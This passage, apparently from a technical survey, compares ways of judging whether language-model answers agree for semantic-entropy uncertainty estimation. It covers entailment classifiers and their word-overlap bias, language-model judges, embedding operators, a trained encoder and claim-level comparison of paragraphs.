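| Subsequence | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Constituent | 5.3% | 40.7% |

RoBERTa is much better at detecting swapped words, but it still usually labels a hypothesis as entailed when it is a run of words copied from the premise. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar bias in large language models after ordinary fine-tuning. These models often had low confidence in the correct answer on such pairs.

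Ravuru and Srivastava also measured how shared words affect the entailment probability. They had GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs that shared many words so that they shared fewer but kept the same correct label. The probability fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. The rewriting also changed other features of the sentences, so this is an upper estimate of the effect of shared words.

### When the question's words could do harm

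HANS covers only pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the whole range. They trained classifiers on MNLI, tested them on SNLI, and sorted the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. These are RoBERTa's accuracies at several levels:

| Shared words in the hypothesis | Pairs with entailment | Pairs without entailment |
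|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 93.6% |
| 40% to 60% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 80% to just under 100% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| All | 99.7% | 17.6% |

The bias towards entailment appears abruptly when every word is shared. When few words are shared, the classifier is biased against entailment and misses many true entailments.

Including the question increases the word overlap between short answers. "Paris" and "Rome" share no words, but with "What is the capital of France?" in front of both, six of the hypothesis's seven words, or 86%, appear in the premise. At that level of overlap, RoBERTa recognised far more of the true entailments than it did with no shared words, and rejected almost as many of the false ones. If the same held for answers, including the question would prevent many wrong splits and cause few wrong merges.

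Including the question is risky when it names the possible answers. If "Who is older, Ann or Bob?" comes before both "Ann" and "Bob", every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, although the answers are opposites. RoBERTa was right on only 17.6% of the SNLI pairs that had this complete overlap but no entailment. A classifier needs the question in order to match "Bob" with "the second one", but the question may also make it match "Bob" with "Ann".

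These figures may not carry over directly. The shared words in SNLI describe a scene, while a repeated question contains no claim, and a classifier might learn to discount it. The tests also used BERT and RoBERTa rather than DeBERTa. Every pair in DIVER-QA contained the question twice, yet the newer DeBERTa accepted only 77 of the 814 bad answers (9%). It rejected 19% of the good answers, so its more common error was being too strict.

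This also makes it risky to train the bias away. Rajaee and colleagues tried a method that penalises the main classifier for relying on patterns that a much weaker classifier can learn. RoBERTa's accuracy on the HANS pairs without entailment rose from 48.2% to 71.4%, but its accuracy on the true entailments fell from 98.5% to 79.3%. A grader that already rejects too many good answers would probably reject even more of them.

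### How to test the question's effect

A clean test would use one classifier and one set of answers, and change only the input format. It would need at least four versions:

1. the answers alone;
2. the question in front of both answers;
3. an unrelated question of the same length in front of both;
4. each answer rewritten with its question as a statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris".

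The third version adds shared words but no useful information. If it raises the entailment probability of "Paris" and "Rome" as much as the real question does, the shared words are responsible for the increase. If only the real question makes "Bob" match "the second one", the classifier is using the question's meaning. The fourth version gives the same information as the real question in a form closer to the classifier's training data, though it still adds many shared words.

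Each version would need its own cut-off, fitted on questions not used in the test, because the extra shared words could shift all the probabilities. The results should include separate counts of wrong merges and wrong splits, and separate figures for questions that name their possible answers. Otherwise a large gain on ordinary questions could hide a serious failure on these.

DIVER-QA already has the human verdicts needed to run this test for grading, which would take 3,000 classifier runs per version. For comparing sampled answers, the test could start with the 131 questions whose answers an annotator sorted by meaning.

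## Entailment models compared with general language models as judges

A general language model with a suitable prompt can compare two answers without special training in NLI. In DIVER-QA, GPT-4o graded answers against a reference about as well as an entailment model did. Grading takes one judgement per answer, but grouping ten sampled answers can take 90, so the cost and consistency of each judgement matter much more for grouping.

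### The choice of GPT-3.5 in 2024

Farquhar and colleagues considered both DeBERTa, an entailment model, and general language models such as LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. For the general models, they wrote a prompt that gives the question and two texts, labelled "Possible Answer 1" and "Possible Answer 2", followed by "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" The model must reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral. With both kinds of judge, the program makes each comparison in both orders.

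The article uses GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between sentence-length answers because the model's judgements agreed well with human raters' and led to good detection of wrong answers. The detailed comparison is in the supplement.

The main experiment used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each answered 400 questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open, SVAMP and BioASQ, which covers the life sciences. The models had no passages to consult and had to answer in one brief but complete sentence, and their answers averaged 96 characters. Ten answers to each question, generated at a temperature of 1, went into the clusters. GPT-4 graded another answer, generated at 0.1, against the reference.

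In this experiment, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.687.

These results are good evidence for grouping sentence-length answers by meaning. But they don't show that GPT-3.5 groups answers better than DeBERTa, because none of the three alternatives uses clusters. A comparison with the 2023 results can't show this either. In a blog post about the 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues list several other changes, including a new entropy formula, newer models and longer answers. They also fixed bugs that made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

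The post also describes a case where the clustering wrongly treated a model's answers "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same when it was asked repeatedly what encephalitis inflames. The brain is part of the central nervous system, so entailment holds in only one direction, and the difference matters for this question. Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend looking at real examples before relying on the method.

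### A test with 100 answers per question

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares the two kinds of judge on the 131 questions whose answers an annotator sorted by meaning. McCabe and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo write the questions and kept those with several correct answers. They named the dataset POTATO, short for "Plethora Of accepTable cATegOries". GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 answers to each question.

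They compared each program's clusters with the annotator's in three ways:

- Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the program and the annotator both put together or both keep apart.
- The Fowlkes–Mallows index looks only at pairs placed together. It is the geometric mean of two shares: the program's matches that are correct, and the annotator's matches that the program found.
- Normalised mutual information measures how much an answer's cluster in one grouping reveals about its cluster in the other. It is 0 if it reveals nothing and 1 if the groupings are identical.

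The third measure, normalised mutual information, detects a failure that the others largely miss. Suppose nine of ten answers are "Asia" and one is "Africa", and a program puts all ten in one cluster. It is right about 36 of the 45 pairs, so pairwise agreement is 0.80, and the Fowlkes–Mallows index is 0.89. But the mutual information is 0, because a single cluster does not distinguish between the answers. If the program gave "Africa" its own cluster but also put one "Asia" in a cluster by itself, pairwise agreement would be about the same, 0.82, while normalised mutual information would be 0.67.

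The table gives the results for questions whose answers had several meanings. The embedding methods group answers whose vectors lie within a chosen distance of each other, either directly or through a chain of neighbours. The last method adapts the distance to the data.

| Method | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge, with the question | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
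| DeBERTa-v3, without the question | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Embeddings, adaptive distance | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The judge and DeBERTa are nearly tied on two measures, but the judge is ahead on mutual information, possibly because DeBERTa merged more of the rare answers with common ones, as in the "Africa" example. This is a guess, since the scores don't separate wrong merges from wrong splits. Embeddings did about as well as either with a small distance and much worse with a large one, so a user would need labelled examples to choose the distance.

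The test is somewhat unequal because the judge, unlike DeBERTa, saw the question and had written the answers itself. The questions call for answers of one or a few words, which suits an entailment model. McCabe and colleagues chose DeBERTa for the rest of their work because it performed about as well and cost less.

They also report scores for questions on which all 100 answers had one meaning. Pairwise agreement on these was 0.80 for the judge and 0.89 for DeBERTa, but the figures may contain an error. The embedding method's mutual information falls from 0.65 at the smallest distance to 0.25 at the largest, much as it does on the other questions. It should not fall here, because a larger distance should merge more answers and every merge is correct. The 11% rate of wrong splits implied by DeBERTa's score is therefore also doubtful.

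### Teaching a model when to say "I don't know"

Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, compared the judges by their effect on training a model to abstain. They sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and computed semantic entropy. They then trained the model to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions with high entropy and to give its usual answer to the rest. They did this once with DeBERTa judging entailment and once with Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

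To score the trained models, they used a distance from ideal behaviour. With N questions, C correct answers and I incorrect ones, it is

$$AED = \sqrt{\frac{I^2+(N-C)^2}{2N^2}}$$

A model that answers everything correctly scores 0, one that answers everything wrongly scores 1, and one that never answers scores 0.71.

| Answers and test questions | Llama as judge | DeBERTa | Before training |
|---|---|---|---|
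| Sentences, same source as training | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Sentences, different source | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.425 |
| Short phrases, same source | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.467 |
| Short phrases, different source | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.525 |

The choice of judge made little difference for short phrases. For sentences, training on Llama's judgements improved the model, while training on DeBERTa's made it slightly worse.

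The language-model judge's advantage on longer answers is concentrated in biomedical questions. In the first row, about four-fifths of the gap comes from the two experiments that included BioASQ. With BioASQ alone, the scores were 0.353 for Llama and 0.438 for DeBERTa. With TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SQuAD alone, the gap was only 0.012 to 0.022. DeBERTa's weaker results may therefore be due more to biomedical language than to sentence length. A language model with 70 billion parameters was probably trained on far more biomedical text than DeBERTa was.

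Tjandra and colleagues also gave Llama worked examples of entailment, which may explain some of its advantage. In one example, the answer "He met a pie-man" is neutral towards an answer that lists a pie-man, a horse, a cow and a fox. In another, "Anne Boleyn is the wife of Henry VIII" entails "Anne Boleyn is the answer", which makes sense only given the question. Examples like these let a user define what counts as a match. An entailment model would usually need further training to learn the same definition.

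### Tests with newer judges

Newer models have since replaced the judges in these experiments. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared several judges on pairs of actions by AI agents, such as commands to a software tool. GPT-4.1's labels matched those of GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 95% to 98% of the time, but matched those of DeBERTa-v3-large only 41.6%.

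This test is hard for DeBERTa because the pairs are commands, and "entailment" means that two commands do the same job. A general model can follow that new definition, whereas DeBERTa applies what it learned from ordinary sentences. The agreement between the language models suggests that GPT-4o-mini's judgements are similar to those of newer models, which makes the POTATO results less likely to be out of date. It doesn't prove that the judgements are right, because the models could all be making the same mistakes.

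In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label examples from ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that people find hard to agree on. The models matched the human label on 59.7% to 72.0% of the MNLI pairs and 71.2% to 85.3% of the SNLI pairs, so no model averaged more than about 79% across the two parts.

A small DeBERTa can do about as well on such pairs. After Kohli trained one further on about 2,000 ChaosNLI pairs, it reached 77% to 78% on held-out pairs from both parts. Training on the same dataset gave it an advantage, but the result still shows that suitable training data can make up for a large difference in model size. This is one of the better arguments for using an entailment model, at least for someone willing to collect labels.

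A panel of language models may not help much either. Li and colleagues found that the models often made the same errors, so that by one measure the panel's 32 votes were equivalent to only about two independent votes. They also compared the share of the panel that chose each label with the share of people who did. On the MNLI pairs, the panel's shares were about as accurate as those from 2.3 randomly chosen people. They estimated that adding any number of similar models would raise this number only to 2.4.

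On short answers, replacing DeBERTa with a newer judge may improve the clusters little. Lamb and colleagues audited DeBERTa's clusters with Claude 4.5 and found them accurate in 94% of cases. The 2026 paper *SENECA* still groups answers with a DeBERTa-v3 classifier. It puts the question before each answer but omits the instruction to answer in a single sentence, which would add irrelevant text.

### What the comparisons cost

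In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues describe a general language model as the easiest judge to use, but slightly more expensive. They estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question once, and suggest that about five answers are enough.

The amount of text the judge must read rises quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers need between 18 and 90 judgements, depending on how much they agree. At about four characters per token, ten answers of average length in the 2024 experiment contain about 240 tokens. For each judgement, the judge reads the question, two answers and the instructions, which total roughly 110 tokens, so in the worst case it reads about 10,000 tokens.

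Using a general language model as the judge still takes little compute for a single important question, but it may take too much for a large experiment. To estimate the true semantic entropy, McCabe and colleagues took 100 answers per question from each of five models, on about 9,000 questions. Even if all 100 answers agreed every time, clustering them would take 198 judgements per question and model, or about nine million in total. Skipping identical answers would reduce this considerably, but it's easy to see why they used a small classifier.

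There are other ways to save money. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o-mini with the 2024 prompt and store each reply, so they never pay for the same comparison twice. A judge could also decide whether two answers mean the same thing in one call instead of two or, unlike an ordinary entailment model, sort all ten answers at once. Both of these shortcuts change the task, so a user would have to check that the judgements remain accurate.

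### Whether the judge gives the same result twice

Anyone with a saved copy of a DeBERTa model can run it again years later and get the same labels, except perhaps on near ties, but users of a commercial language model depend on the company to keep it available. McCabe and colleagues wanted to follow the 2024 method but had to use GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI was retiring GPT-3.5. An open model such as Llama-3-70B avoids this problem, though it needs much more hardware than DeBERTa.

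A language model's replies can also vary from one run to the next. *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy* (2024), a reimplementation of the method, sets GPT-4o's temperature to 1 for both answering and judging, so the judge's replies are partly random. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this randomness, but Abichandani and colleagues point out that differences in hardware and numerical rounding can still change a model's output.

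Small inconsistencies add up, as an entailment model's errors do. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly replying "neutral" each time, about one in six questions with ten equivalent answers would get a spurious extra cluster. Storing the judge's replies makes the result repeatable, but it also preserves any mistakes in them.

### Reading the reply

DeBERTa's output is always three numbers, but a language model may reply in a form the program wasn't written to handle. The program that Min and colleagues describe looks for the word "entailment" anywhere in the reply, so it would count "There is no entailment" as entailment, which could merge different answers. The GPT-4o reimplementation accepts only the exact reply "Entailment", so it would reject a correct judgement if an explanation followed it, which could split equivalent answers.

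These errors come from the program rather than the judge, and they're fairly easy to prevent. Lin and colleagues found that a small share of the ratings they requested from a language model were hard to extract. When McCabe and colleagues adapted the prompt for grading, they asked for the number between two tags and included an example. A well-written program would also reject any reply it can't interpret and ask again.

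### Getting a probability

An entailment model produces its probabilities in a single run, which makes it convenient for graph scores such as $U_{EigV}$. A language-model judge gives only a label unless the user can see its token probabilities. Without those probabilities, the user can estimate them by repeating the prompt and counting the replies. Farquhar and colleagues did this when they asked GPT-4 whether its own answers were true, running each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

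For entailment, ten repetitions would raise the maximum from 90 judgements per question to 900. The estimates would still be rough, because if the judge replies "entailment" 80% of the time, the share of "entailment" in ten replies will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. That share would also measure only how consistently the judge gives the label, which may differ from the chance that the label is correct.

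But many uses don't need a probability. Kernel Language Entropy works best with labels alone, and a language-model judge could supply those directly.

### Choosing a judge

The case for a general language model is strongest when answers use specialised vocabulary, take an unusual form or must be judged by a particular definition of agreement. An entailment model is a better choice for large numbers of short, ordinary answers, especially if the results must be reproducible. Farquhar and colleagues returned to DeBERTa for short answers about biographies because it gave a higher AUROC there.

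A better judge won't always help. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), three DeBERTa-v3 models with 70 to 435 million parameters all had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. The paper attributes this to the answering model, which gave the same answer every time to 40% of the questions, leaving no disagreement for any judge to find. But all three DeBERTa models also tended to put paraphrases in separate clusters, averaging 4.7 to 5.4 clusters per question, compared with 3.6 for a method based on word overlap. A different kind of judge might therefore have done better on the other 60% of the questions.

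Testing both judges on the answers in question is the surest way to choose between them. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested entailment judges against the majority label of three people on 55 pairs of steps from solutions to practical problems. With that many pairs, an accuracy of 90% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test can identify a bad judge but can't show which of two good judges is better.

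A program could also combine the two, using DeBERTa's judgement for most pairs and a language model's for pairs to which DeBERTa gives a middling entailment probability. If a fifth of the judgements were unclear, a question that needed 90 would take only 18 calls to the language model. This would save most of the cost, but it would miss the pairs that DeBERTa gets wrong with high confidence. Nobody seems to have measured how common such errors are among language model answers.

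## Answers that state the same fact at different lengths

Strict bidirectional entailment treats the answer "Charles Darwin." as different in meaning from a sentence that also gives the date of *The Origin of Species*. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024) argue in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* that such splits overstate a language model's uncertainty. In one of their examples, two answers say that mitochondria supply cells with energy, but one adds "in the body", and DeBERTa-large doesn't find entailment in both directions.

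In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi argue that the step that compares two answers limits these methods more than the formula applied afterwards does.

### Operators and aggregators

Hoche and colleagues split each method into two parts. An operator s takes the question x and two answers, and returns a number for how well the answers agree. Running it on every pair of N answers fills a matrix S. An aggregator F then turns the matrix into an uncertainty score U:

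$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S)$$

In semantic entropy, the operator returns 1 if two answers entail each other and 0 otherwise, and the aggregator clusters the answers and computes the entropy of the clusters. Kernel Language Entropy has a different aggregator but also relies on an entailment model. Another method, COS, uses the cosine similarity of two embeddings as its operator, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. COS's aggregator divides the eigenvalues of S by N, so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy.

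Researchers have mostly changed the aggregator. Liang and colleagues say that later entailment-based methods keep the clusters and change another step. Farquhar and colleagues found that switching between existing operators made little difference, but Hoche and colleagues think this is because none of those operators suits the task.

### Each operator on its weak point

To show this, they built pairs of answers to NQ-Open questions and measured the average similarity each operator gave the pairs. The last column shows the results for an encoder they trained.

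| Pair | Same answer? | Existing operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model: 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | Entailment model: 0.27; sentence embeddings: 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | Sentence embeddings: 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | No | Llama's internal vectors: 0.87 | 0.35 |

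Each row shows the average over 1,000 pairs, except the last, which has 491. The score is the entailment probability averaged over both directions. Each pair in the first row consists of the shortest and longest correct answers among 20 answers to the same question. For the third row, a language model replaced the correct fact with a plausible wrong one, such as Alfred Wallace for Charles Darwin, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged.

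Extra detail alone can't explain an average entailment probability as low as 0.29. Even if every long answer added a detail, a perfect entailment model would average 0.5. The averages for the two directions add up to only 0.58, so the long-to-short average can't be higher than that. If most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the strict rule would match at most about 29% of these pairs, and non-defeating entailment at most about 58%.

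Leaving the question out of the model's input could explain part of this. Hoche and colleagues' general definition puts the question in front of each answer, but their description of these tests doesn't mention it. When Balamurali and Cheng included the question with both the answer and the reference, their entailment model accepted 81% of the answers that people had judged correct. They also compared full answers with short references, but used a newer DeBERTa.

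Including the question can also make the judgments worse. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, put each answer into a template with the words "Question" and "Answer" before giving it to Microsoft's MNLI classifier. The template lowered the entailment probabilities, even for nearly identical answers, so they stopped using it. They give no figures, but one would expect the opposite effect from a classifier that treats shared words as a sign of entailment.

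The table also shows each existing operator only where it does badly. It omits the entailment model's score for the Darwin and Wallace pairs. If that score were 0.02, a lower cut-off might still separate many matching answers, which average 0.29, from contradictions. The trained encoder has a similar problem, since its score of 0.57 for a sentence and a bare name is not far above its 0.45 for a changed fact.

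### Reconciling 0.29 with accuracies above 90%

Kuhn and colleagues found that their entailment model was correct on more than 90% of the answers they checked by hand. Hoche and colleagues used a larger DeBERTa, so a weaker classifier probably doesn't explain their much lower figure.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the pairs were chosen. If all 20 answers to a question are correct, they form 190 pairs, and the test uses the pair with the greatest difference in length. Kuhn and colleagues' TriviaQA prompt contained ten examples with very short answers, so the model's answers would have been short too. The 94% accuracy that Lamb and colleagues reported was also for short answers.

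The two figures also measure different things. One is the share of correct judgements on samples that included answers with different meanings, while the other is an average probability on matching answers only. When the long answer adds a date, a correct "neutral" in one direction alone lowers that average.

Length seems to matter for detecting wrong answers too. Hoche and colleagues didn't limit answer length, and semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.58 on TriviaQA. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) asked for answers "as briefly as possible" and got 0.77 to 0.79 with the same measure and dataset. The two studies used different language models, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap of about 0.2.

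In Hoche and colleagues' experiment, semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing on WebQuestions, another set of factual questions. Its AUROC was 0.49, and with Phi-3.5-mini it was 0.44. A possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that a model adds more varied details on subjects it knows well, so its correct answers split into more clusters than its wrong ones.

### Embeddings as a replacement

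Grewal and colleagues proposed replacing entailment with the average cosine similarity between embeddings. For M answers with embeddings $e_1$ to $e_M$, their uncertainty score is

$$SEU(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

They give three pairs of answers that agree but fail the strict rule, with similarities of 0.97, 0.93 and 0.89. But Hoche and colleagues' contradictory pairs averaged 0.91, within the same range. The similarities came from different encoders, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a high similarity doesn't guarantee agreement.

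Other work has found the same weakness. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence about research grants left it more similar to the original (0.98) than changing "may be" to "may very well be" did (0.96). In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), language models described real people, and a judge decided whether they had recognised the person. The descriptions had an average similarity to the reference of 0.88 when the model recognised the person and 0.80 when it didn't, but the scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate the two groups.

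Embeddings can work well when wrong answers look different from right ones. On question-answering data from HaluEval, a collection of true and false answers, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.941 for plain cosine similarity and 0.748 for a small entailment model. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) also used HaluEval but reports a 100% false positive rate for an embedding-based detector, because most of the false answers the paper examined were subtle rewordings or plausible inferences. Results on one set of false answers therefore don't reliably predict results on another.

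The operators' failures on specially built pairs are an equally poor guide to their usefulness. The sentence encoder that gave contradictions an average similarity of 0.91 had an AUROC of 0.679 with the COS aggregator, close to the 0.682 of the best entailment-based method in the same experiment. On the POTATO questions in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, embeddings with a suitable distance also grouped answers about as well as DeBERTa.

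In Grewal and colleagues' own experiments on short answers, their embedding-based score matched or beat semantic entropy for all nine combinations of model and dataset. On NQ-Open, it accepted 74% to 78% of the correct answers, against 56% to 67% for semantic entropy. They took this as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. But their score also accepted more of the wrong answers, 22% to 33% against 17% to 23%. Each method had its own cut-off, and a more lenient cut-off raises both rates. Subtracting the wrong-answer rate from the correct-answer rate partly corrects for this, and the difference is 3 to 7 percentage points larger for the embedding-based score.

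Raveendran and colleagues kept the clusters but formed them from embeddings of each question and answer together. They used K-medoids, which chooses K of the answers as centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. They chose K by looking for compact, well-separated clusters. Their method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

However, the average AUROC over the 20 combinations was only 0.005 higher than semantic entropy's, and each score had a reported uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.04. Raveendran and colleagues used correctness labels to tune two settings for each combination, which could explain an advantage that small. The results are reasonable evidence that embeddings can replace an entailment model on short answers, but not that they are better.

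Another flaw in the published procedure is that it considers only groupings with at least two clusters, unless all the embeddings are practically identical. If nine answers are "Paris" and one is "It's Paris", it has to split them, although semantic entropy was originally designed to merge such answers.

### Training an encoder on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues wanted an operator that responds to a changed fact but not to a difference in length. They started with a pretrained sentence encoder, sentence-t5-large, and gave it the question together with one answer at a time. The encoder averages the final vectors of all the tokens and scales the result to unit length, giving a vector $\phi_i$ for each answer. The similarity of two answers is the inner product $\langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle$, which is the same in either order.

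For training data, they had Llama-3.1-8B answer 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times each, and a larger language model marked every answer right or wrong against the reference. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. Each training example is a triplet of answers to the same question: a right answer (a), a second right answer (+) and a wrong answer (−). For a batch of B triplets, the loss is

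$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\max\bigl(0,\ \langle\phi^a_k,\phi^-_k\rangle - \langle\phi^a_k,\phi^+_k\rangle + m\bigr), \qquad m = 0.2$$

Suppose the first right answer has a similarity of 0.80 to the second and 0.91 to the wrong one. The loss is 0.91 − 0.80 + 0.2 = 0.31, so training pushes the wrong answer away and pulls the right ones together. If the similarity between the right answers stays at 0.80, the loss is zero once the similarity to the wrong answer falls to 0.60 or less.

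The loss depends only on the gap between the two similarities, so it doesn't make 0.5 the natural boundary between a match and a mismatch. Hoche and colleagues still used 0.5 for their clusters, to avoid tuning the threshold on the test data. With discrete semantic entropy, this gave an average AUROC of 0.724, and a threshold of 0.7 would have given 0.751. The improvement is slightly puzzling, because a threshold of 0.7 would probably separate most pairs of a full sentence and a bare name, whose similarity averaged 0.57. Perhaps few of the sampled answers were bare names, or perhaps the stricter threshold detects wrong answers better while grouping answers less accurately.

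The encoder takes much less computation because it reads each answer only once. To compare all pairs of 20 answers, an entailment model runs 380 times, once for each order of each pair, while the encoder runs 20 times. Hoche and colleagues measured more than a second per question for the entailment model and 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for the encoder.

### Results with the new operator

They tested the encoder with three text-only language models and three that also accept images. Each model answered questions from three datasets, making 18 combinations. None of the encoder's training data came from these models or datasets. The table gives the average AUROC before and after the change of operator.

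| Aggregator | Original operator | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entailment | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | Entailment | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, heat kernel | Entailment | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, Matérn kernel | Entailment | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| COS | Sentence embeddings | 0.679 | 0.759 |

Two further baselines, COS with Llama-style internal vectors and a method that uses token probabilities from a single answer, bring the total to 126 comparisons. The encoder improved results in 120 of them. The comparisons are far from independent, since several of the methods are closely related and all use the same 18 sets of answers, but the improvement is still too regular to be chance.

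The improvement is also uneven across datasets. For Kernel Language Entropy with the Matérn kernel, the strongest baseline, about 70% of the improvement comes from TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Its AUROC fell slightly on ADVQA, a set of deliberately difficult questions about images.

The results support a moderate version of the claim about operators. With an entailment model as the operator, switching from semantic entropy to the Matérn kernel raises the AUROC by 0.072. Keeping that kernel and switching to the trained encoder adds another 0.074, so in this comparison the aggregator mattered about as much as the operator. With the encoder, however, all five aggregators in the table are within 0.035 of each other, so the choice of aggregator seems to matter less when the operator is good.

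The baselines leave out two simple remedies, non-defeating entailment and a language-model judge, which could directly assess whether two responses give the same answer to the question. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses such a judge and takes its probability of "yes" relative to "no". Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a specially trained encoder.

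### What correctness labels build in

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is false for "Name a continent on Earth", where the loss would train the encoder to give "Asia" and "Africa" similar representations. An encoder that learned to do this would give lower uncertainty scores on questions the model gets right, which would raise its AUROC even though the answers differ in meaning.

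A bigger gap is that the encoder isn't trained on pairs of wrong answers. No example shows that two answers naming Madrid as the capital of France agree, or that "Madrid" and "Rome" disagree. Hoche and colleagues argue that the encoder still learns equivalence rather than truth, because training shows it only which answers should be close together. As evidence, they report a similarity of 0.98 for two sentences that both name Madrid, almost the same as for two that name Paris. But this is a single example, and an easy one, because the two sentences contain the same words in a different order. They report no similarity for two different wrong answers.

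The encoder could also learn signs of error unrelated to the answer's content. If Llama hedges more when it is wrong, pushing hedged answers away from confident ones would reduce the loss, even if that separated two answers naming the same person. Such an encoder might detect errors well but would measure agreement poorly.

The choice of wrong answers matters a lot. In one of their experiments, the third answer in each triplet came from a different question, and the AUROC with COS was 0.705, compared with 0.679 for the untrained encoder and 0.759 for the full method. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore depends on contrasting right and wrong answers to the same question. The encoder may have learned to find the key fact, to recognise signs of error, or both.

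Another test suggests that it does find the key fact. Tokens with longer vectors influence the average more, so Hoche and colleagues checked which token had the longest vector in each of 232 correct TriviaQA answers. That token was part of the reference answer in 72% of cases, compared with the 3.9% expected for a randomly chosen token. The improvement also carried over to other language models and to questions about images, so it is less likely to be due to a quirk of Llama's style.

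A direct test would use only wrong answers. People could label pairs of them as agreeing or disagreeing, with a range of lengths in both groups. If the encoder measures agreement, it should give the agreeing pairs higher similarity scores. Until someone runs this test, there is better evidence that its scores can detect errors than that they measure whether two answers agree.

### Extracting the short answer first

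A program can also remove differences in length before comparing answers. When Pishehvar and colleagues asked a small model for the capital of Australia, several of its answers named Canberra but added invented history and statistics. The entailment model put these answers in separate clusters, and the entropy reached its maximum even though nearly all the answers agreed on the capital. To fix this, they reduced each answer to its final number or last sentence before clustering.

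On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, this version of semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. The extracted answers are numbers, so a program could compare them without an entailment model. The rule is riskier for ordinary prose. If an answer names Canberra in its first sentence and then describes the city's history, the last sentence contains only the history. A language model could extract the answer more reliably, but this would require one extra call for each sampled answer.

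Extraction also discards any disagreement about the details. The model was consistent about Canberra, so low uncertainty is right for someone who only wants the name of the capital. But the score does not reflect the invented history, which anyone reading the whole answer will also see.

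## Paragraph-length answers: comparing them whole or claim by claim

Extracting the short answer works only if the question has one. A language model asked for a biography or an explanation of a disease writes a paragraph with many statements, any of which could be wrong. A program can compare such paragraphs whole, or break them into claims (single factual statements) and check each one separately.

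### Why accurate paragraphs rarely match

One paragraph entails another only if it supports every claim in it. Suppose two answers make ten claims each, and each claim has an independent 0.95 chance of being supported by the other answer. The first answer then entails the second with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the two entail each other with probability of about 36%. For ten such answers to share a cluster, nine of these two-way comparisons would have to succeed, which would happen for about one question in 10,000.

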